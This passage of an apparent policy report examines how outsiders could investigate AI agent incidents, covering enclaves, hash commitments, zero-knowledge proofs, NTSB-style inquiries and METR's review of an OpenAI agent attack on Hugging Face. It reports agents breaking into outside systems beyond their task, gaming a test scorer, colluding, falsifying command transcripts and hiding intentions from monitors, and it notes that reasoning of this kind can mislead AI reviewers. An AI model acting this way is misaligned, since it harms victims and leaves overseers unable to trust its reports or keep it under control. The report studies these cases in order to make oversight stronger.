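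The hardest decision is who may see the training records. Anthropic's evidence that dropping the exercises contributed to the misconduct is its comparison of the released model with a retrained copy. An investigator who saw only the two median scores would have to trust that the company had chosen fair tests and reported all the results. To check this, the investigator would need to read the exercises and the grader's instructions, and have someone rerun the comparison on both models. The weights can stay on Anthropic's computers throughout.

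## Ways to examine a model without taking a copy of it

An investigator can rerun a model without having a copy of it. The developer can run the model on request, or a sealed computer can run it without showing either side what the other has supplied. These arrangements differ in how much the investigator learns and how much secrecy the developer gives up.

### Levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What stays uncertain | What the developer reveals |
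|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts only | What the agent did and wrote | Whether it would have acted differently | Reasoning text, stolen credentials, attack methods |
| Queries to the model | How it answers questions and handles new tasks | Whether this version is the one that acted | Little more than customers see |
| Replays run by the developer on request | Whether edited evidence changes the action | Whether the developer reported every run | Results only |
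| Replays run by the investigator | The same, with follow-up tests the developer didn't expect | Where the behaviour came from | Large amounts of output, which could help train a rival |
| Activations | Signs of awareness that the model didn't write down | What those signs mean | Clues to the model's internal design |
| Weights and training records | Whether training contributed | What staff knew but never recorded | Nearly everything a competitor would want |

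The access an investigator needs depends on the question. NTIA noted that someone looking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs. It also quoted a commenter who thought auditors should be able to simulate the access of someone who had stolen the model. For the Mythos 5 package, the transcript shows what the agent did, but testing an explanation of its behavior requires replays.

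A developer that runs the replays itself could repeat them until it gets a result it likes. The investigator can make this harder by deciding beforehand which edits to make, how many replays to run and what counts as a harmful action, and by asking for every output.

Training records also help an investigator judge how far to trust a transcript. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about how to cheat, and the model sometimes learned to hide its intentions instead. An investigator who didn't know about such penalties might take harmless-looking reasoning at face value.

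### Two reviews of Toyota's software

Between 2000 and 2010, American drivers filed more than 3,000 complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The US road safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could have caused it. The investigators were American and the code belonged to a Japanese company, so the inquiry had some of the same difficulties as a cross-border AI investigation.

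NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the team's access to designs, engineers and source code as "unrestricted". But the team had to read the code in Toyota-controlled offices in California and agreed not to take it away. Toyota supplied the computers, so NASA encrypted its own analysis tools and interim results. NASA sent Toyota more than 100 formal requests. The two sides met several times a day, and engineers in Japan worked on NASA's questions overnight. The software study lasted four months and concentrated on one model, the four-cylinder 2005 Camry.

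NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no way for the software to open the throttle wide without recording a fault. In its report, NASA warned that the lack of proof did not mean this could never happen. The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement sounded more definitive, quoting a NASA engineer as saying there was "no evidence" that electronics had caused large unintended accelerations.

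People suing Toyota then hired their own experts. Their lawyers asked for about 8 million lines of code, according to IEEE Spectrum. Starting in January 2012, Michael Barr, a specialist in the software inside machines, led a team of seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety advocacy group, reported that guards stopped anyone from carrying paper in or out and from wearing a belt or watch. Such terms are common in lawsuits. In *Firmware Forensics*, Barr writes that the parties tend to agree on them or a judge orders them.

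His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list several points on which NASA had been missing information or had been wrong.

| Subject | What NASA had | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of memory errors | An assurance that the hardware did this | The 2005 Camry had no such protection |
| Memory set aside for running functions | A figure of 41% in use | Up to 94% in use |
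| Backup copies of critical values | A belief that the software always kept them | No backup for some values, including the throttle command |
| Software on the chip that monitors the main processor | No source code | Code that failed to detect some main-processor failures |

NASA had stated the error correction as fact in its report. Barr testified that Toyota had made the claim to NASA in an email. Toyota could not have given NASA the monitoring chip's code from its own files, because its supplier, Denso, had written the code and Toyota had never received it. A Toyota engineer admitted this under oath.

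In road tests, experts for the plaintiffs stopped one of the Camry's software tasks. The throttle stuck open and the car accelerated for about 30 seconds, past 90 miles an hour, before anything intervened. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury blamed the software for a fatal crash, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) wrote that his team had found the malfunction NASA was looking for.

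Barr was working for the people suing Toyota, and the road tests showed only that the fault could happen, not that it had in Oklahoma. He conceded that he couldn't identify the defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. He makes a stronger case that NASA's information was incomplete. His team worked under tighter security than NASA's and still found more, so the confidentiality rules probably didn't hold NASA back. NASA had too little time, lacked the code for one chip, and relied on statements it seems not to have checked against the hardware. Barr's team could also build on NASA's work and use sworn testimony from Toyota's engineers.

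Barr also advises asking for the company's list of known faults, which can be more useful than the code. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be its record of its models' earlier misconduct in tests. Irregular, the firm that supplied Anthropic's test environment, may, like Denso, hold files that Anthropic has never seen.

### Managed access to weapons sites

Arms inspectors may have to search a site where the host has legitimate secrets and may also be hiding a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out a procedure for such cases called managed access. Any member country may request a challenge inspection of a site in another, and no inspector may be a citizen of either country. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it negotiates how much they see.

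The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. It may also limit how many buildings inspectors enter, as long as they choose which ones. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern by other means. Before the inspectors arrive, the host must also start recording which vehicles leave the site. An AI developer should similarly have to stop deleting logs even before anyone has settled who may read them.

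Britain had completed six practice inspections at its own government sites by November 1990, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1990). *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports a British official's conclusion that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. Inspectors in these exercises became suspicious when their hosts were too helpful. No country requested a real challenge inspection in the convention's first five years, so the lessons came from exercises in which both sides wanted the system to work.

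Britain and Norway tried something closer to what an AI investigator needs. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an exercise in which British inspectors watched Norwegian hosts dismantle a mock nuclear bomb containing radioactive cobalt. The two countries had jointly designed a detector, called an information barrier, that measured the radiation inside a sealed container, showed only a green or a red light, and then deleted the measurements. The hosts supplied the inspectors' notepads and read their notes, but the inspectors marked the seals with their own random pattern of glitter so that nobody could swap the seals.

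The detector worked every time, and the inspectors could follow the container from start to finish. But they could not confirm that the object inside was the declared weapon to begin with. Norway and the United Kingdom called this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it.

### Commitments, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a file without showing them. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. An outsider could guess the contents of a short log entry by hashing each possibility, so the developer adds a long random number *r* and publishes

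*c* = H(*r*, file)

where H is the hash function. To open the commitment, it shows the file and *r*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The developer can also arrange the hashes of many log entries in a tree, which lets it reveal one entry and prove that the entry belonged to the set without revealing the others.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a key that nobody can extract to sign a statement of exactly which program the enclave is running. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to use enclaves to test a model when the developer will not share its weights and the auditor will not share the test questions. Both sides send encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the test and signs a result that includes hashes of the model, test program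 and questions.

Their prototype used ordinary processors to run publicly available tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose 8 billion weights anyone can download. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors, which produced only 2.04 tokens a second without the enclave. If an investigator needed 172 replays and the model wrote 10,000 tokens in each, the prototype would take about 11 days and cost about $100.

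Leading models are far larger than this one. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the weights to fit them into memory, and the compressed model scored 51.4% on one accuracy test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. An investigator should insist on the original weights, because a compressed copy might behave differently at the critical step. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics chips with built-in enclaves to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft already offers a commercial service that runs language models in enclaves, and that Anthropic has published its own design. But protecting customers' prompts is simpler than replaying an agent's run with all its tools.

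Enclaves also require both sides to trust the chip's maker. Amazon made the enclave in the prototype and is a major investor in Anthropic, so a foreign investigator might hesitate to rely on it in a case about Claude. Running the test on chips from several makers would make a false result less likely, but a flaw in any of the chips could leak the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It shows mathematically that the committed weights produced a certain output from a certain input, and it reveals nothing else about the weights, but generating it takes a lot of computation. *DiFR* and the other studies in the table below report very different speeds, partly because they measure different tasks.

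| System | Model size | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose system, as reported in *DiFR* (2025) | 7 billion weights | About 44 minutes per token |
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the steps it covers, on a 512-token text |

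In *zkLLMPoT*, a model 104 times larger took only 8.3 times longer. But an agent's transcript is much longer than 512 tokens. If each replay covered 50,000 tokens and the time grew only in proportion to length, proving 172 replays of the 13-billion-weight model would take about 25 days. It would actually take longer, because the time needed for the slowest part of the calculation grows faster than the length of the text. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer, so that many computers can work on it at once and the investigator can check each part against the published commitment.

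*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster check. The developer commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and the investigator asks to see a random sample of paths through the calculation that the developer can't predict. This is not a zero-knowledge proof, because the developer has to show the weights on those paths, and an investigator who made thousands of checks could collect a good deal of the model.

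For now, enclaves are the practical choice for full replays. Investigators could use zero-knowledge proofs to confirm a few short steps that a finding depends on.

### A protocol for the Mythos 5 package

Suppose a foreign investigator wants to check Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 published its package despite signs that its internet access was real. The investigator could proceed as follows.

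1. Soon after discovering the incident, the developer publishes commitments to the weights, to the software connecting the model to its tools, and to the logs.
2. The developer gives the investigator the transcript in confidence. The investigator prepares edited versions and a rule for deciding which actions count as harmful.
3. Both sides inspect the program that the enclave will run. The enclave starts, and its chip signs the program's hash.
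4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the investigator sends the encrypted transcripts. The enclave hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the commitment.
5. The enclave runs 86 replays of each version, the number calculated earlier for detecting a fall from 45% to 25%. A second model makes up the tools' outputs.
6. The enclave signs the counts, releases them and deletes the rest.

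| Step | What it proves | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commitment | The files have not changed since that date | Practically nothing |
| 2. Transcript | What the logs show the agent doing | Reasoning text and credentials, to the investigator |
| 3. Attestation | The enclave is running the agreed program | That program, to both sides |
| 4. Loading | The enclave has the committed weights | Nothing, if the hardware is sound |
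| 5. Replays | Nothing yet | Nothing, if the hardware is sound |
| 6. Signed counts | This model, program and set of transcripts produced these counts | A few bits per count, and hints about the model's weaknesses |

The enclave might report harmful actions in 39 of 86 unedited replays and 38 of 86 with the added signs. The investigator could then confirm, without seeing the model's weights, that the signs made no large difference. The developer couldn't have prepared the model for the edits, because it didn't know what they were.

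Nobody could copy the model from its action rates, because they contain too little information. A count between 0 and 86 has 87 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 87 ≈ 6.4 bits. A thousand such counts would fit in less than a kilobyte, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes.

The rates could still help someone attack the model, because an investigator who tried hundreds of edits would learn which wordings make it misbehave. Norway and the United Kingdom warned of a similar problem in weapons inspections, where answers that are harmless separately can become sensitive when combined. The two sides should therefore agree on a limit to the number of edits and keep the most effective ones secret until the developer has fixed the weakness.

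Returning only rates also hides mistakes in the experiment, such as the contradictory summary in AISI's replays. As in managed access, the investigator could read some of the replays at the developer's site, choosing 30 of the 172 at random. If the program had misclassified a tenth of all 172, the sample would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one error.

### Gaps in the protocol

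Investigators can use the enclave to confirm that it ran the committed model, but not that this was the model that acted. The British inspectors had the same difficulty with the sealed container. It matters because developers keep several versions of a model. Anthropic had trained a second version of Mythos 5 with exercises on impossible tasks, and a dishonest developer in its position could have committed the version it expected to behave better.

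The best remedy is to start keeping records before an incident. If developers published a hash of each model version when they first used it, even internally, they couldn't choose afterwards which version to present to investigators. They could also issue receipts, as in a design by Schnabl and colleagues in which an enclave can sign each answer together with hashes of the model and the prompt. The researchers suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to show which model was controlling the car.

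After an incident, the enclave can test whether the committed model is likely to have written the agent's text. It calculates the probability that the model would have produced each token in the original transcript, then does the same for the developer's other versions. If the model that wrote the text typically gives each token a probability 1% higher than another version does, the evidence favours it by only 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 to 1 after 100 tokens, but by about 21,000 to 1 after 1,000 tokens, though the exact figure would vary widely by chance.

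The test should use text that the developer couldn't have altered, such as the package Mythos 5 published or the thousands of edits that OpenAI's agents left on the wiki. The enclave must also use the original sampling settings and allow for small numerical differences between computers, a problem that *DiFR* addresses. Even then, the test can only compare versions that the developer hands over. The investigator would need deployment records and staff interviews to find out whether there were others.

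Missing logs are harder to detect. A commitment covers only the logs the developer includes, so a commitment to the logs of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July would have left out the fourth, which the company found later. The developer may also have edited the logs before committing to them. OpenAI's officials reportedly knew of the wiki takeover weeks before the public did, and a hash published at the end of those weeks would not reveal changes made during them.

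Developers can prevent later tampering by chaining the log entries as they write them. Each new hash then covers the new entry and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If the developer sends the latest hash from its chain of log entries to an outside body every hour, it can't later change or remove the entries that hash covers without creating a mismatch. The hashes don't reveal runs that the developer never logged. Investigators can look for those by comparing the logs with records that others keep, such as bills for computing time, network traffic and the victims' own files. If the bills show 1,000 hours of use and the logs account for only 900, the developer needs to explain the other 100 hours.

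The commitment should also cover the prompts, filters, monitors and suppliers' settings, since a model may behave differently without them. NASA's experience suggests starting with a list of every component and who holds its code. If Toyota's main software had run in an enclave, the enclave would have signed the results correctly, but the examination would still have left out the monitoring chip.

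None of these methods explains where the behaviour came from. An enclave could run the released Mythos 5 and Anthropic's retrained copy on the same exercises and report both scores. This would confirm that the two models behave differently, but not that the extra training exercises were the only difference between them. *zkLLMPoT* is part of research on proving how a developer trained a model, but its largest test was on a model with 13 billion weights. Until such proofs work for the largest models, an investigator will have to go to the developer's site and read the exercises and training records.

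## Who controls the evidence, and whether outside investigators are independent

An enclave can prove which model it ran, but someone must still decide which files go into it, what questions to ask and how much of the answer to publish. If the developer makes all those decisions, an outsider can verify the computation and still miss important information. An investigator's independence has five parts, and an inquiry can have some without the others.

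- Choosing the investigator. A company that picks its own investigator can avoid critics, and can decline to invite back anyone whose last report was harsh.
- Paying. A fee gives investigators a reason to please whoever pays it. Free computing or staff time can have the same effect.
- Setting the scope. A truthful report can mislead if the worst events fall outside its dates or its list of questions.
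- Selecting the evidence. Investigators who see only the records a company has picked out can't easily tell what is missing.
- Approving publication. A company's right to delete passages limits what readers learn, and may also affect what investigators write in the first place.

After an air crash in the United States, the law largely gives the NTSB control of the evidence and independence as an investigator. The NTSB is still weakest on evidence, because the people who understand an aircraft best usually work for the company that built it.

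### The party system

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) admits companies as parties to its investigations. A party is an organisation whose staff, products or operations were involved in the accident and which can supply technical experts. The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it depends heavily on these experts. It decides which companies to admit, and they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

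The companies' experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and focused on a particular subject, such as engines or maintenance records. They help collect and check the facts but take no part in the NTSB's analysis. A company that disagrees can submit its own proposed findings, which go into the public file. Until the NTSB releases the evidence, a party may not publish any of it without permission. Otherwise a company could use its early access to release only the facts that suited it.

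In April 2018, Tesla lost its party status in the NTSB's investigation of a fatal crash. A Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, on 23 March, killing the driver. Tesla published blog posts emphasizing that the barrier's crash cushion was already damaged and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. The NTSB removed Tesla for releasing incomplete information, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave so it could keep talking about Autopilot. In 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane, which Tesla's early account had left out, and that the driver had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone.

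Boeing broke the same rule in June 2024. In January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. At a briefing for reporters, Boeing shared unpublished information and gave its own views on the causes. Two days later the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering and barred the company from questioning witnesses at a hearing in August, though Boeing remained a party to the investigation.

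Neither penalty was severe, and Tesla hardly seems to have minded. But the NTSB could risk losing a party's goodwill because it can subpoena the party's records. An AI investigator without that power would lose access to the evidence if it lost the company's cooperation. The party system also has an inherent conflict of interest because the companies helping to establish the facts may have to defend lawsuits over the same accident, as RAND, a research institute, warned in a 1999 study for the NTSB.

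### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack reversed these roles, because OpenAI controlled what the investigators could publish. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

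On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gave it as 7 to 13 July, and the work was concentrated on those dates, since virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

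| Out of scope | Question left open |
|---|---|
| Agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May | Did OpenAI have earlier warnings? |
| Agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | How much control did they gain? |
| How the behaviour arose in training | What was the root cause? |
| What the agents would have done in other circumstances | Could the harm have been much worse? |
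| Safeguards, and OpenAI's own response | Could OpenAI have prevented the attack, and will its remedies work? |

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators could use Sol but not the internal model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't replay that model's decisions with edited evidence, a test Anthropic later ran on Mythos 5.

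The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. What they received grew a great deal between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators learned about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then some 200 more | They couldn't judge whether the set was complete |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The set covered only about 30% of the activity in the attack |
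| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The set covered a little over 90% of activity on the agents' main message board |

OpenAI had assembled the first sets by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it used a simpler rule and included every run from the test that mentioned the board's address. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had AI agents search for their writers. This search traced 93 messages to the exact action and probably identified the writers of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the transcripts include the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's traffic. The sample alone doesn't quite support that claim, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure just under 95%. But the test is a good one, and any investigator who receives files from a developer could use it.

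Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected passages by hand. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. A small country's investigators might struggle to pay for that much model use.

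One AI reader overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. The AI readers also tended to favor the attackers. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the AI summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission. Since Sol had also taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific case of this. Having another company's model repeat some of the work would have been a useful check.

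### What the agents wanted, and what they falsified

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. According to the ExploitGym paper, about 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found one another through a software store they shared. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

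Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated.

Wijk and colleagues present fairly good evidence that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. In July, The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's account as a break-in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues' AI readers examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or earlier transcripts in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, but many agents were already sure that their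 tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to steal one. This matters for preventing a repeat because taking out the impossible tasks might have removed the motive, while better protection for the answers would not have.

The agents also tried to help one another, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

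At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified commands. The agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success. The true number of falsified transcripts could be higher, because a skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

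Methods that protect logs from later tampering, such as a chain of hashes, don't detect entries that were false when they were written. Investigators therefore need to compare a transcript with records from machines that the agent didn't control, and the victim may be the only one who has those records.

The copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July has a similar weakness. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the board, and could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those days because the period was out of scope. OpenAI itself had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the shared software store during a security response.

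### Was the access too narrow?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the general scope and terms, and it states at the front that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the internal model. Training details are recognisable as trade secrets, but it seems unlikely that a rival could build anything from a hundred short quotations.

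The prospect of future work also put a less visible pressure on the investigators. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator wouldn't have the same worry, because Boeing can't decide whether the NTSB investigates the next crash.

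Critics think the arrangement gave OpenAI too much control. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects intellectual property as an excuse for avoiding outside examination. In remarks published by the institute, she points out that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets.

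The scope also fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations into the motives behind an AI's misconduct and into how training and deployment produced those motives. OpenAI's terms covered the motives but not how training produced them.

They also excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. Less than two weeks after METR published its report, outsiders revealed the wiki takeover, which OpenAI officials had reportedly known about for weeks. An investigator free to ask about similar incidents might have revealed the takeover sooner.

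The reply to the critics is that OpenAI let the investigators return twice when they found gaps in the data. It gave them more than four times as many transcripts as they had at first and raised the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions at some length while the company was still working out what had happened. The extra visits mattered because the investigators discovered the falsified commands only on the third visit.

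That answers the complaint about missing transcripts, but not those about the scope or the missing model. Each extension was also OpenAI's choice. On 3 August METR asked for a broader set of data, and offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe what was missing. OpenAI took that option at first, but eleven days later agreed to supply most of the data. Being allowed to report what was missing probably helped METR, since a company may prefer to hand over more files than have a report say it withheld them.

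### Anthropic's missing transcripts

Anthropic's first search shows how a company can overlook an incident without meaning to hide it. In July it used an AI agent to find test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and reviewed about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic said in September that this search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR, and discovered the fourth incident in it. METR's request for a complete set of records had improved the evidence before METR read any of it.

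Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but less so than the huge number makes it seem. If the search caught only half of all serious incidents, it would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four known ones. Anthropic also knew about those four when it designed the search. Both the reviewer and the model under review were Claude, and Anthropic found, when it tested one of its monitors on that transcript, that reasoning like Mythos 5's can mislead an AI reviewer. An outside investigator could test the search by planting realistic examples of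 misconduct among the transcripts and counting how many it found.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it more time and access than its agreement with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR also has much less material to review, because the four incidents involved only seven runs. It will examine the fourth incident, which Anthropic had not yet studied in depth.

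METR does not appear to have published a report on the incidents by early December. Eight weeks from Anthropic's announcement on 9 September ended on 4 November, though the work may have started later or overrun. METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, and their terms suggest that METR's position is improving. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. They expected different terms in future. By November, under the terms described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

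A developer's right to redact evidently doesn't stop METR from disagreeing with the developer in public. In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

### What Hugging Face could find out alone

Hugging Face investigated the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Its agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

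Hugging Face first tried to investigate the break-in with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests. The requests had to include the attackers' commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the attack log from leaving the company.

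METR ran into the same problem at OpenAI, until the company supplied a version of Sol without the filters. A victim has no host company to ask for an unfiltered version. Developers could approve trusted investigators in advance, but a victim might then have to send its logs to the company whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable model ready on one's own hardware is safer, at least for organisations that can afford the computers.

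Hugging Face correctly recognised the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. It couldn't tell which model was behind them, and wrongly suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face did not learn more until the week OpenAI admitted responsibility. Nothing in Hugging Face's log could have shown that the attackers were trying to pass a test, so police working from the log alone would probably have looked for a criminal.

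Hugging Face, though, had better evidence than anyone else of what happened inside its systems, and METR relied partly on Hugging Face's timeline. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later counted 17,613 actions and corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

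Few victims could do as well as Hugging Face, an AI company that has its own security staff and also hired outside specialists. The wiki had a moderator deleting pages by hand, and at least two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins.

### Scoring the inquiries

The table shows whether each part of an inquiry was independent of the company whose product was involved. The last column separately shows whether the investigators could see that company's records.

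| Inquiry | Choice of investigator | Funding | Scope | Evidence | Publication | Access to the company's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, with companies as parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, but not the main model |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Probably | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Yes, under the agreement |
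| Anthropic's own assessment | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face's own inquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Hugging Face has the best score for independence but found out the least about why the attack happened. It wasn't neutral, since it was also examining its own security. To its credit, it disclosed that weaknesses in how it processed datasets had let the agents in. Anthropic has the worst score, but it published evidence against its own first explanation. The scores indicate how much a reader has to take on trust, but they don't measure whether an inquiry's findings are true.

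METR had only partial control over the scope of its investigation at OpenAI and over what it could publish, and the limits on scope did more damage. Redactions kept some quotations, numbers and technical background from readers. The limits on scope left them without an independent answer on whether OpenAI had earlier warnings or how training had produced such persistent agents. OpenAI could have let METR choose the dates and questions and still kept its right to redact trade secrets from the answers.

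## What happens when a developer or a state refuses

METR could examine only the events and records that OpenAI had agreed to, because no law required the company to give it access. Governments can threaten companies with penalties, but they have much less power over each other. Even in aviation, which has the most developed rules, nobody can force a country to finish an investigation.

### The limits of Annex 13

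Paragraph 6.5 of Annex 13 requires the country leading an accident investigation to publish its final report as soon as possible and, if it can, within twelve months. A country that misses the target must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing the investigation's progress and any safety issues. Both rules are Standards, so they bind ICAO's members. But ICAO can't seize a country's evidence or finish the investigation itself.

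Many countries fail to publish final reports on air accidents. Stovold and colleagues cite IATA figures showing that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had led to a published final report, which leaves about 116 without one. Some of these investigations were probably slow rather than obstructed. Britain's air accident investigators had more than 25 field investigations open in May 2026, the oldest from June 2022, and nobody suspects a cover-up. According to Stovold and colleagues, the most common cause of delay is a parallel court case, because some countries suspend the safety investigation until the criminal one is over. Other countries lack specialists or are investigating accidents that involved their own agencies.

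Other countries have two remedies. One, under paragraph 6.3, is to have their comments appended to the report, as France and the United States requested in the case of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. ICAO limits appended comments to specific technical points on which the two sides could not agree. Readers can then see that experts disagree, but this remedy is available only if there is a report.

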